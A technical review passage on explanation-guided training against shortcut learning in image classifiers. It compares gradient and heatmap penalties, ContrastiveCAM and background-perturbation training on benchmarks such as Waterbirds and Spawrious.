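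A stronger test removes the shortcut and measures accuracy. Ross and colleagues built a dataset in which each row combined measurements of an iris flower with measurements of a tumour, and both sets of measurements matched the label. A model with standard training was 92% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test rows. When they trained with a penalty on the input gradient for the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without those measurements.

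### Decoy MNIST

Decoy MNIST applies the same kind of test to images of handwritten digits, adding a grey square in one corner whose shade indicates the digit in the training set. Standard training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on test images, where the shades were random. Penalising the gradient inside the squares raised test accuracy to 96%, matching what the same network reached on digits without squares.

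This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the network relied on, because random shades would have lowered the accuracy of a network that still used them. However, the annotation was unusually helpful because it marked the shortcut itself in every training image. An object mask for a bird marks the whole background as irrelevant without showing which part of it is misleading.

Later replications also found that the penalty improves accuracy, but by different amounts. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports 98.8% accuracy on Decoy MNIST with the penalty, the same as for training without the squares. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) found that worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% with standard training to 85.4% with the penalty. Their method, which keeps the gradient small throughout a region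 around each image, reached 94.7%.

Ghitu and colleagues also found that the penalty quickly became less effective when fewer images had masks, which makes the 50 annotated pictures of the colour experiment look like a best case. However, they reduced weight decay along with the number of masks, which may explain some of the decline, since they argue that the penalty of Ross and colleagues depends heavily on weight decay. That dependence would be a further drawback, because weight decay limits the use of core features as much as the use of shortcuts.

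On real photographs, the gains were smaller or less reliable. Ghitu and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on a set of plant images rose from 52.5% to 64.8%, but with a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs. On ImageNet photographs with masks, they scored how sensitive the network was to changes on the object relative to changes elsewhere. This score rose only from 48.5 to 51.6, while accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.5%.

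*Interpretations are useful* (2019) tested the penalty on a shortcut with no fixed location, using digits whose colour gave away the answer in training. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing because no set of pixels contained the colour but not the shape. The paper's own method, which penalises a different kind of explanation, reached 31.0%.

Gradients can also be penalised inside the network, where the background may be easier to isolate than in pixels. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using their own version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its matching background. They measured how the internal representation of DINOv2, a large pretrained network, shifted when the same bird appeared on water instead of land, and penalised the class score's dependence on that shift. Worst-group accuracy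 rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured that dependence. They needed no masks, but they needed 64 birds pictured on both backgrounds, and half of those pictures are mismatched images, which the training set lacked.

### Finding another explanation without masks

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure called "find another explanation" for cases where nobody has marked the irrelevant pixels. It trains a network in the standard way and computes the input gradient for every training image. It then marks the pixels whose gradient is at least some fraction, often 0.67, of the largest in the image, and trains a new network with a loss that penalises the gradient at those pixels. Each repetition marks more pixels, and the procedure stops when accuracy drops or the heatmaps stop changing. This produces a series of networks that rely on different evidence, and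 a person who knows the subject chooses among them.

In the two-cue model with matched backgrounds, the input gradient for the bird is only 0.3 times that for the background. A cutoff of 0.67 therefore marks only the background, and the next model has to learn the bird. On the colour pictures, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third had noisy heatmaps and low accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained without grey squares, but by the last round some predictions depended on the squares again.

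The procedure fails when the first network uses both cues at once. Ross gives an example in which either of two features is enough to separate the classes. The first network combined them equally, so the procedure marked both as irrelevant and left the next network nothing to use. Ross then trained two networks together and penalised any similarity between their input gradients, and each network used a different feature. On Waterbirds-100, either version could at best produce one network that uses the water and another that uses the bird. Someone would still have to pick the one that uses the bird, although that takes far less work than drawing masks.

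### Correcting explanations during training

Explanatory interactive learning involves that person in training. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, start from active learning, in which a program picks the unlabelled examples whose labels would be most useful and asks a person to label them. In their version, the program also shows its prediction and a heatmap for it. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the heatmap highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part. The program retrains with the correction and picks the next example. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) review this and related approaches in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*.

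Such a correction is in effect a mask for the part of the image that misled the network, so training can use it in a gradient penalty. Teso and Kersting mostly used another method, which works with any classifier. They added copies of the example with the same label but random values in the marked part, so that this part no longer predicted the label. They compared the two methods on pictures of clothes with grey squares like those in Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training image, and 85% with three or five copies. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. The comparison involved no human participants and assumed that every training image had complete and correct annotations.

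Corrections helped only when the classifier could separate the two rules. On the colour problem of Ross and colleagues, the corrections had little effect on a linear classifier that spread its weight over many features, but they clearly changed the rule learned by a similar classifier that favoured a few.

Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students to judge a simulated program from its answers. Without heatmaps, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% with heatmaps that eventually highlighted the right pixels and fell to 12% with heatmaps that never did, although the answers were the same each time. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) likewise found, in a study of 106 people, that wrong heatmaps reduced trust in correct answers. People evidently judge a classifier by its heatmaps, so a penalty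 that moved the heatmap without changing what the network relies on would lead them to trust the network more than they should.

Schramowski and colleagues applied the approach to a real problem, detecting a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves. They had ordinary colour photographs and hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some beyond the visible range. A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), which seemed too good for such a difficult task. Its heatmaps showed that for diseased leaves it relied mainly on the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently when the leaf was infected.

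A plant biologist examined the heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers then retrained the network with masks of the leaf tissue, applying a version of the penalty to its last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Accuracy fell to 95%, and the heatmaps moved to the leaf, often to the disease spots. The researchers had no test images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background of the existing ones with a uniform average. When they averaged over the backgrounds of the training images, accuracy was 81% for the original network and 87% for the corrected one. When they averaged over whole images, it was 50% (chance) and 82%. The corrected network therefore depended less on the agar.

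The same correction did not work fully on the colour photographs. No setting of the penalty stopped that network from using the background, and its accuracy barely changed, from 89% to 87%. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to colour photographs recording only visible light. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on light outside that range, where the leaf itself showed clear signs of disease. Penalising the background works much less well when the object contains too little evidence for the network to use instead.

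## Penalising heatmaps from deeper layers

For the sugar beet network, Schramowski and colleagues penalised the heatmap from the last convolutional layer instead of one at the pixel level, and many later methods do the same. Pixel gradients in an ordinary network are noisy, and Rao and colleagues suspect this makes them hard to train against. Computing them also requires a backward pass through every layer, while a heatmap from the last convolutional layer requires one only through the few steps after that layer.

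A convolutional layer applies the same set of small pattern detectors at every position in its input. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 outputs a grid of seven by seven cells, each holding 2,048 numbers. Each number measures how strongly one learned pattern is present around that cell. The values of one pattern across the grid form a channel.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

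*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the best-known heatmap of this kind. To explain the score for "waterbird", a program first runs the photograph through the network and stores the channels. It then computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every channel, and averages these gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel. Finally, it multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and sets negative totals to zero:

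heatmap = ReLU(Σ_c α_c A_c), where α_c = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂A_cᵢⱼ.

Here f is the class score, A_c is the c-th channel, α_c is its weight, i and j give the position of a cell, and Z is the number of cells.

Averaging the gradients can hide evidence. Suppose a channel has the values 1 and 3 in two cells, where the gradients are 2 and −2. The average gradient is zero, so the channel adds nothing to the heatmap. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies values and gradients cell by cell before adding the channels, which gives 2 and −6 for these two cells. It also keeps the negative scores.

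Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, build on the fact that HiResCAM's cell scores add up exactly to the class score if the layers after the last convolution amount to a weighted sum with no added constant. In that case, an object mask splits the class score into a part from the object's cells and a part from the background's cells. A ResNet-50 averages each channel over the grid before taking the weighted sum, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, and Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients doesn't change them. For this network, the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps therefore differ only in the negative scores.

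Both methods assign evidence to cells rather than pixels. Each cell in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 can receive information from the whole photograph, so a cell over the bird may also carry information about the water around it. Background pixels can therefore affect the prediction even if every background cell has a score of zero.

### B-cos explanations

Rao and colleagues also tested B-cos networks, whose design makes a heatmap part of the network's calculation. A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results. A B-cos unit also multiplies this sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the inputs and the weights. In the usual version, an angle of 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5, halves the output. A unit can therefore give a large output only if its weights closely resemble its inputs, and training tends to produce weights that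 look like parts of the objects.

For a given image, each cosine is a fixed number that can be multiplied into the unit's weights. Every layer then multiplies its input by a matrix, and the product of these matrices is a single matrix, W(x), for the whole network. A pixel value's contribution to a class is that value times the corresponding entry in W(x), and the contributions add up to the class score, as in a linear model with different weights for every image. Because W(x) depends on the whole image, a new background can also change the contributions of the bird's pixels.

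The existing software treated W(x) as a constant when computing gradients, so a penalty on the heatmap could not have changed the network through W(x). Rao and colleagues wrote a version that does not treat W(x) as a constant.

### Four losses on one heatmap

Rao and colleagues compared four ways to turn a heatmap and a mask into a loss. In the formulas below, aᵢ is the score at position i, âᵢ is that score divided by the largest score in the map, mᵢ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and n is the number of positions.

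- L1: (1/n) Σ |mᵢ − âᵢ|
- Per-pixel cross-entropy: the average of −ln âᵢ over the positions inside the mask
- RRR*: the sum of âᵢ² over the positions outside the mask
- Energy: −(sum of aᵢ inside the mask) / (sum of all aᵢ)

RRR* applies the penalty of Ross and colleagues to any kind of heatmap and counts negative scores as well as positive ones. The other three losses treat negative scores as zero.

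Take a map with scores of 0.5 and 0.1 inside the mask and 0.2 and 0.2 outside. Dividing by the largest score gives 1 and 0.2 inside and 0.4 and 0.4 outside. L1 is then (0 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.40, cross-entropy is −(ln 1 + ln 0.2)/2 = 0.80, and RRR* is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The share of the scores inside the mask is 0.6/1.0 = 0.60, so the Energy loss is −0.60. Changing one part of the map at a time shows what each loss rewards:

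| Scores inside; outside | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1; 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.5; 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 0.5, 0.1; 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0, 0.1; 0.2, 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

L1 rewards a map that fills the mask evenly and is empty elsewhere. This is a poor target when the mask is a box, because the box's corners are background. Cross-entropy also rewards filling the mask, but it does not directly penalise a shortcut. It is already perfect in the second row, where the background scores are untouched. RRR* depends on the background scores relative to the largest score. Energy rewards shifting evidence from the background to any part of the mask, so a network can concentrate on the bird's head and ignore the corners of the box.

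Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes none of these losses, so a network cannot reduce them just by making the whole heatmap fainter. It can reduce a penalty on the raw input gradient this way, by becoming less confident.

### Boxes on 1% of the images

On Waterbirds-100, Rao and colleagues used the Energy and L1 losses with boxes on a random 1% of the training images. In their main result, which penalised the pixel-level heatmap of a B-cos network, the Energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and the L1 loss raised it to 51.1%.

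They call waterbirds on land the worst group, but landbirds on water did worse in most of these runs. Their full results also include an ordinary ResNet-50, with the penalty on either its pixels or its last convolutional layer:

| Network | Loss and layer | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | No penalty | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos | L1, pixels | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
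| B-cos | Energy, pixels | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary | No penalty | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary | L1, pixels | 46.1% | 51.1% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary | Energy, pixels | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary | L1, last layer | 57.1% | 55.4% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary | Energy, last layer | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |

By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy in the B-cos network rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. In the ordinary network, the Energy loss raised it from 39.6% to 56.1% when applied at the last layer. When applied at the pixels, the same loss lowered that network's accuracy on waterbirds on land. These figures are averages over four runs with the penalty and two without, and some vary by several points between runs, but the advantage of the last layer for the ordinary network is large. Rao and colleagues got these gains without using any mismatched images for tuning.

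Most of the other tests used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs that may contain several kinds of object. The Energy loss gave the largest share of the heatmap inside the boxes, while L1 gave the best overlap between heatmap and box. Both results are expected, because the Energy loss is the negative of that share and L1 trains the heatmap to fill the box. A more informative result is that, where object outlines were available, the Energy loss also put more of the evidence inside the box on the object itself.

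To imitate careless annotation, the researchers enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. The heatmaps of networks trained with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those of networks trained with L1 got much worse. This fits the formulas, since L1 rewards heatmaps for filling the whole box. In another test, annotating 25 photographs, 1% of the training set, raised the share of the heatmap inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy. However, these tests measured heatmaps on photographs with ordinary backgrounds, so they don't show that loose boxes are equally harmless when a shortcut no longer predicts the class.

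When Rao and colleagues penalised a B-cos network's heatmap at an intermediate layer instead of at the input pixels, training was 1.7 times as fast and the pixel-level heatmaps improved about as much.

### Target regions from a text prompt

Petryk and colleagues' method, GALS, gets the target region from CLIP instead of from drawn boxes. CLIP converts images and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when a caption fits an image. Petryk and colleagues computed the similarity between each training image and the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", then applied Grad-CAM to the similarity score to mark the parts of the image that make the caption fit.

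They averaged the maps for the two phrases and scaled the result to between 0 and 1, giving a soft mask A with intermediate values in uncertain regions. They then trained the classifier on its usual loss plus λ Σ |(1 − A) · ∂y/∂x|, where y is the classifier's output and x the pixels. The main version of GALS uses a deep heatmap from CLIP as the target but penalises the classifier's pixel gradients. Penalising the classifier's Grad-CAM instead gave lower validation accuracy on Waterbirds-95 (84.4% compared with 87.3%, averaged over the two classes).

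On Waterbirds-100, GALS raised worst-group accuracy from 34.3% to 56.7%. On Waterbirds-95, the gain was smaller, from 73.1% to 76.5%. CLIP reached only 43.5% on the worst group when it classified birds directly as waterbirds or landbirds. GALS needs CLIP only to locate the bird, which CLIP did much better than telling the two kinds apart.

The prompt can also specify a different task for the same images. With phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", GALS raised worst-group accuracy at classifying the backgrounds of Waterbirds-100 images from 72.9% to 80.2%. This is good evidence that the target region helps resolve the ambiguity in the labels, though Petryk and colleagues used balanced validation images to help choose their training settings.

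On ordinary photographs the effects were mixed. Accuracy at distinguishing five red meat dishes rose from 67.4% to 71.2%. In a test of recognising apparent gender, the network misclassified 22.6% of women as men, down from 28.6%, but its accuracy for men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%. Petryk and colleagues also show pictures in which CLIP marked the wrong region and the classifier did not learn to ignore the distraction.

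Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Attribution to Action* that poor automatic masks can do more harm than good. Such masks can include background, which leaves the shortcut available, or omit part of the object, which removes useful evidence. They blurred everything outside the mask in test photographs and found that several trained classifiers were less accurate with masks from a general segmentation program than with those from their own method, ALIGN.

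ALIGN trains a second network to produce the masks. This network learns to select a small, smooth region that makes the classifier confident in the right label, while the rest of the image leaves it unsure. The classifier learns to match its Grad-CAM to that region. These masks fit the classifier well, but they come from the same labels it trains on. On Waterbirds-100, selecting a patch of water could meet the mask network's objective, just as selecting the bird could, so ALIGN cannot supply the missing information that a prompt or a drawn mask provides.

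### How a background score can disappear from the heatmap

Most of these penalties use only the correct class's heatmap. Setpal and Liu point out that this can fail when the network compares several classes. The usual final step, softmax, turns class scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the prediction unchanged. Because the HiResCAM scores in a class's heatmap add up to its class score, adding any one map to every class's heatmap also leaves the prediction unchanged.

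Suppose the correct class gets a score of 1 from the object and 3 from the background, while a rival class gets 2 from the object and 0 from the background. The correct class wins by 4 to 2. Now subtract 3 from both background scores:

| | Correct class: object, background | Rival: object, background | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 3 | 2, 0 | 4 and 2 |
| After | 1, 0 | 2, −3 | 1 and −1 |

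The correct class still wins by 2, and its probability is unchanged. The share of its heatmap inside the object mask has risen from 25% to 100%, the best possible value for the Energy loss. But the background still determines which class wins, because the rival class would win by 2 to 1 on the object alone.

A network can make this change easily. Suppose one channel detects water, and its weight in the last layer is 3 for the correct class and 0 for the rival. Lowering both weights by 3 removes the water from the correct class's heatmap, but the prediction still depends on it just as much. The change can only alter the heatmap through the channels the network has, but a network that relies on a shortcut is likely to have a channel for it.

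The flaw does not affect every classifier. Two-class networks with a single output, such as Setpal and Liu's Waterbirds networks, have only one score, positive for one class and negative for the other, so there is no second heatmap to shift. Rao and colleagues used a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so shifting all the scores changes the probabilities.

### ContrastiveCAM and the loss built on it

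Setpal and Liu's remedy is to subtract one class's heatmap from another's. If A_k is the HiResCAM of class k, the ContrastiveCAM of class k against class k′ is

C(k, k′) = A_k − A_k′.

Subtracting the rival class's heatmap from the correct class's cancels any map added to both. In the example, the difference for the object is 1 − 2 = −1. For the background, it is 3 − 0 = 3 before the change and 0 − (−3) = 3 after it. Both times, the object favours the rival and only the background favours the correct class.

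These differences also determine the prediction. The softmax probability of class k is 1 / Σ exp(f_k′ − f_k), where f is the total score and the sum runs over all classes k′. Since f_k − f_k′ is the sum of C(k, k′) over all the cells, the probability can be computed from the ContrastiveCAMs alone. A cell that is zero in all of them contributes nothing to the final weighted sum. However, information from the corresponding region of the image may already have reached other cells in earlier layers, so Setpal and Liu go too far when they conclude that the region has no influence.

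For a correct class t, the usual label error, called cross-entropy, can now be written as

ln Σ_k exp(−Σ_object C(t, k) − Σ_background C(t, k)).

Training reduces it by increasing C in any cell, whether on the object or in the background. Setpal and Liu change one part of the formula, replacing −C in the background cells with its absolute value:

ln Σ_k exp(−Σ_object C(t, k) + Σ_background |C(t, k)|).

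They call this context-regularised cross-entropy. In the example, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.13, which is low because the prediction is right. The new loss is ln(1 + e^4) = 4.02. Training can lower the new loss by reducing the background's contribution or finding more evidence on the object, but not by relying more on the background.

The new loss is the ordinary loss computed as if every background cell counted against the correct class at its present strength. A low value therefore means that the object's evidence would outweigh the background's even in this worst case, but the background's contribution need not be zero. If the object contributes 8 and the background 3, the derivative of the loss is only 0.0067, so there is little pressure to reduce the background's contribution, although it still supplies 27% of the evidence.

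With an ordinary heatmap penalty, the label error pushes helpful background scores up while the penalty pushes them down. The new loss avoids this conflict and has no λ to tune, which helps when the validation set is as skewed as the training set. It also adds little training time. In a ResNet, the maps follow directly from the channels and the last layer's weights, so the longest ImageNet runs took 6.1 hours instead of 5.5, while the other methods took between 8 and 12.

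### Comparison with other methods

Setpal and Liu started from networks already trained on ImageNet and ran each method three times. They used 7 by 7 grids and, by changing one step in the network, 14 by 14 grids. For Spawrious and ImageNet, they generated the masks with existing segmentation programs.

The comparison also includes context masking and Causal Feature Alignment, which use the masks to alter the image or the network's internal features, and attention branch networks, which learn their own attention map. In the table, "matched" Waterbirds-100 test images have the usual background and "shifted" ones have the opposite background. The Spawrious columns give accuracy on pairings of breed and background not seen in training, where groups of breeds share groups of backgrounds. All figures are percentages.

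| Grid and method | Waterbirds-100, matched | Waterbirds-100, shifted | ImageNet | ImageNet-BG | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, medium | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 × 7** | | | | | | | |
| Standard training | 98.7 | 41.7 | 82.9 | 74.8 | 90.9 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| GALS | 97.5 | 54.5 | 82.7 | 73.8 | 93.5 | 84.6 | 78.7 |
| Energy loss | 96.4 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 74.8 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 81.2 |
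| Causal Feature Alignment | 93.4 | 72.7 | 82.7 | 73.9 | 89.1 | 85.7 | 81.8 |
| Context masking | 91.2 | 61.7 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 92.1 | 85.0 | 78.5 |
| Context-regularised | 94.4 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 75.8 | 95.6 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| **14 × 14** | | | | | | | |
| Standard training | 98.5 | 38.4 | 82.3 | 74.7 | 89.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| Attention branch network | 97.4 | 51.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 64.0 |
| GALS | 97.4 | 63.2 | 82.4 | 75.2 | 95.0 | 87.6 | 84.1 |
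| Energy loss | 96.3 | 51.5 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Causal Feature Alignment | 93.1 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 75.9 |
| Context masking | 92.3 | 64.4 | 80.7 | 75.5 | 91.0 | 85.7 | 80.8 |
| Context-regularised | 94.4 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 96.5 | 92.4 | 88.7 |

The new loss has the best result in every column that tests changed backgrounds. On Waterbirds-100 with the finer grid, it raised accuracy on images with changed backgrounds from 38.4% to 79.1%, while accuracy on matched images fell from 98.5% to 94.4%. The remaining 15-point gap between the two kinds of image means the background still affects the predictions. Causal Feature Alignment came close with 77.5%, and the difference between the two methods is not reliable because the standard deviation over three runs is about four points.

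On ImageNet-BG the gain over standard training is only one or two points. This 2025 set of ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds is not the similarly named benchmark that Bell and colleagues found uninformative a year earlier. The Spawrious gains are larger and vary little between runs. When each breed had its own background in training, the new loss also did best, averaging 93.8% over the three difficulty levels on the finer grid, compared with 87.0% for standard training and 90.4% for GALS.

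Several older methods did worse than standard training in the harder tests. On the coarse grid, GALS lost about one point on ImageNet-BG and almost three on the hard version of Spawrious. Setpal and Liu suspect that the flaw in ordinary heatmaps is responsible. They show pictures from a network trained with GALS in which the ordinary heatmap lies on the object while the ContrastiveCAM lies on the background. But the flaw is probably only part of the explanation. Context masking, which doesn't use heatmaps, also did worse than standard training in both tests. On the finer grid, GALS and the Energy loss both beat standard training on ImageNet-BG, although the flaw applies there too.

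The comparison also disadvantages the older penalties. Setpal and Liu left λ at 1 for all of them. On Waterbirds-100, Rao and colleagues had used 0.05 for the Energy loss, after multiplying it by 100 to make up for having boxes on only 1% of the images. The version of GALS in the table penalises the classifier's Grad-CAM and uses the same masks as the other methods, so it is not the main version that Petryk and colleagues tested. Some of the Spawrious figures for Causal Feature Alignment also appear elsewhere in the results with the same standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

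The Waterbirds result provides little evidence about the flaw, because the networks used there have a single output and their ordinary heatmaps are already contrastive. Any advantage on Waterbirds must come from the form of the loss or from the untuned settings of competing methods. For tasks with many classes, no experiment in the main comparison changes only the heatmap or only the loss, so the value of ContrastiveCAM by itself remains uncertain.

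A test on Hard ImageNet gives better evidence that the loss changes what the network relies on. Setpal and Liu covered the object in grey and counted how often the network still named it. A network that used only the object would have to guess among 15 categories. With the finer grid, the network was still right for 81.2% of the images after standard training, 70.3% with the Energy loss and 37.1% with the new loss. Accuracy on the unaltered images also fell more than elsewhere, from 95.8% to 88.5%. Setpal and Liu attribute the larger drop to the small size of the objects, which cover only 14% of the average image.

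They also randomly rotated, moved and rescaled the masks until the overlap with the originals was only about half. Shifted accuracy on Waterbirds-100 fell only from 79.1% to 76.1%. On the hard version of Spawrious it fell from 88.7% to 80.6%, less than one point above standard training, so how well the method tolerates bad masks depends heavily on the task.

The improvement also depends on the network. On Waterbirds-100 with the finer grid, the loss raised shifted accuracy from 38.9% to 80.4% in EfficientNetV2, another convolutional network, but only from 30.4% to 60.0% in the smaller ResNet-18. Setpal and Liu do not extend the method to vision transformers, which mix information from different parts of the image so thoroughly that a cell no longer corresponds to a location.

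### A second classifier in place of the mask

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use a heatmap penalty without object masks. They train two networks together, one to classify the object and the other to classify the shortcut, such as a land or water background. For each training image, they compute both networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps and penalise similarity between them, which steers the object classifier away from regions the shortcut classifier uses. Every training image needs a shortcut label, which is usually easier to provide than an object outline, but someone must first have identified the shortcut.

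They treat the gradients in the Grad-CAM formula as constants, so the penalty acts only through the channels. This saves computation by avoiding second derivatives, but running two networks still roughly doubles the training time.

Medina and colleagues tried eleven measures of similarity and fully evaluated five. On Waterbirds, eX2L with the best of these measures reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 86.0% for group DRO. On the hard version of Spawrious, eX2L reached 66.3% on the worst group and group DRO 54.4%, though the eX2L result varied by almost nine points between runs. On an easier version, group DRO did better, with 90.3% compared with 88.1% for eX2L.

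It is unclear how much of this comes from the heatmaps. Medina and colleagues trained eX2L with balanced sampling, drawing equally from every group, which is itself a strong remedy for a shortcut. In their preliminary tests on Waterbirds, eX2L's accuracy on the worst group of the validation set was 85.7% with balanced sampling and 53.4% with random sampling. Their main results do not include standard training with balanced sampling, the comparison that would isolate the effect of the penalty. They do include standard training without balancing, but it is a weak baseline, with a worst-group accuracy of 23.7% and a standard deviation of 21 points. They also built their own Waterbirds training environments, in which 27% and 36% of the images are mismatched, so their scores are not comparable with those on Waterbirds-95.

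On Waterbirds-100, both networks would learn from the same labels. The penalty could push their heatmaps apart, but nothing would determine which network uses the bird.

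## Training against changes to the background

A network with a small input gradient at the training images may still respond to larger changes in the background, such as a forest in place of a lake. For this reason, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, by Heo, Piratla and colleagues, proposes altering the background pixels during training and penalising wrong answers on the altered images.

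### Flat at every training image

Suppose one number b describes the background, with b = 0 for land and b = 1 for water, and a network's score for "waterbird" is 3b² − 2b³ − 0.5. The slope of this score is 6b(1 − b), which is zero at both backgrounds. If every training image shows pure land or pure water, the gradient penalty is therefore zero. Yet the score is −0.5 on land and 0.5 on water, so the background alone determines the prediction.

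How far a score can drift in this way depends on how sharply it can bend. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, derive a limit. Let g be the size of the background gradient at a training image and c the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. Moving the background a distance d then changes the output by at most

g·d + (c/2)·d².

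The gradient penalty reduces g, but the second term dominates when the background changes a lot. Reducing c means smoothing the whole model, usually by weight decay, which also makes the model less sensitive to the bird.

Heo and colleagues make a similar argument with two theorems about Gaussian processes, a method that fits a random function to data under an assumption about its smoothness. Their function has two input features, the second of which is the shortcut. Each feature has a length scale θ, roughly the distance over which the function's values stay similar. Let s be the expected value of 1/θ², so a small s means a very smooth function.

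Theorem 1 concerns a function with zero slope along the shortcut at every training point. If the shortcut changes by δ, then

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δs · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵),

where Θ stands for growth at the given rate, up to constant factors. The output therefore changes at least in proportion to δ unless s is small. Both features share the same s, so reducing it also smooths the function along the useful feature.

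Theorem 2 concerns training on perturbed inputs. It uses a quantity C, the largest distance along the shortcut from any possible input to the nearest one on which training has made the error small. The change in output is then limited by

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · s · δ_max · f_max,

where δ_max is the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to its nearest training point, and f_max is the largest value of the function. Better coverage of the possible inputs reduces C, and with it the limit, without any extra smoothing.

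Theorem 1 is best treated as a rough scaling rule. Its proof assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, and the constants hidden in Θ depend on the labels. For example, if every label were zero, the fitted function would be zero everywhere, so it would not change. Theorem 2 does not establish how small C can be. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has tens of thousands of background pixels, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible backgrounds.

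Heo and colleagues also tested the argument on a small neural network. They trained it on points in a plane, with horizontal position as the useful feature and vertical position as the shortcut, so the ideal class boundaries were two vertical lines. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundaries were nearly vertical at every training point but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened them. Training on perturbed points gave nearly vertical lines without weight decay, although a single shortcut feature is the easiest case for perturbations to cover.

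### Three ways to perturb the background

For one image, the new loss is

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + m·e), y), with every |eᵢ| ≤ r.

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, m is 1 on background pixels and 0 on the object, e is the change to each pixel, and r is the largest change allowed. The number α sets the weight of the second term. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for most neural networks, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations.

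Avg-Ex adds random noise to the background several times and averages the resulting errors. This is simple, but random noise is seldom the change that would mislead the network most.

PGD-Ex searches for that change by projected gradient descent, a standard way of constructing inputs that make a network fail. It computes how the error depends on each background pixel, changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than r back to that limit. After seven rounds, it trains the network on the result, which may not be the worst possible background.

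IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on the model's outputs instead of searching for the most harmful background change. Suppose a background pixel can take any value between 0.2 and 0.6, and a unit doubles it and subtracts an object pixel fixed at 0.5. The unit's output then lies between −0.1 and 0.7. The method computes such ranges for every layer, up to the class scores. It then combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others, and trains the model to reduce the error on this combination. If the correct class still has the highest score, no permitted change to the background can alter the prediction.

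These ranges are wider than necessary because each step treats its inputs as independent. If two units both output the same background pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the computed range is −0.4 to 0.4. The excess usually grows with network depth. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers, although they also ran it on networks with seven.

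On skin images, training with PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long as standard training. IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long, about the same as the gradient penalty (2.3 times).

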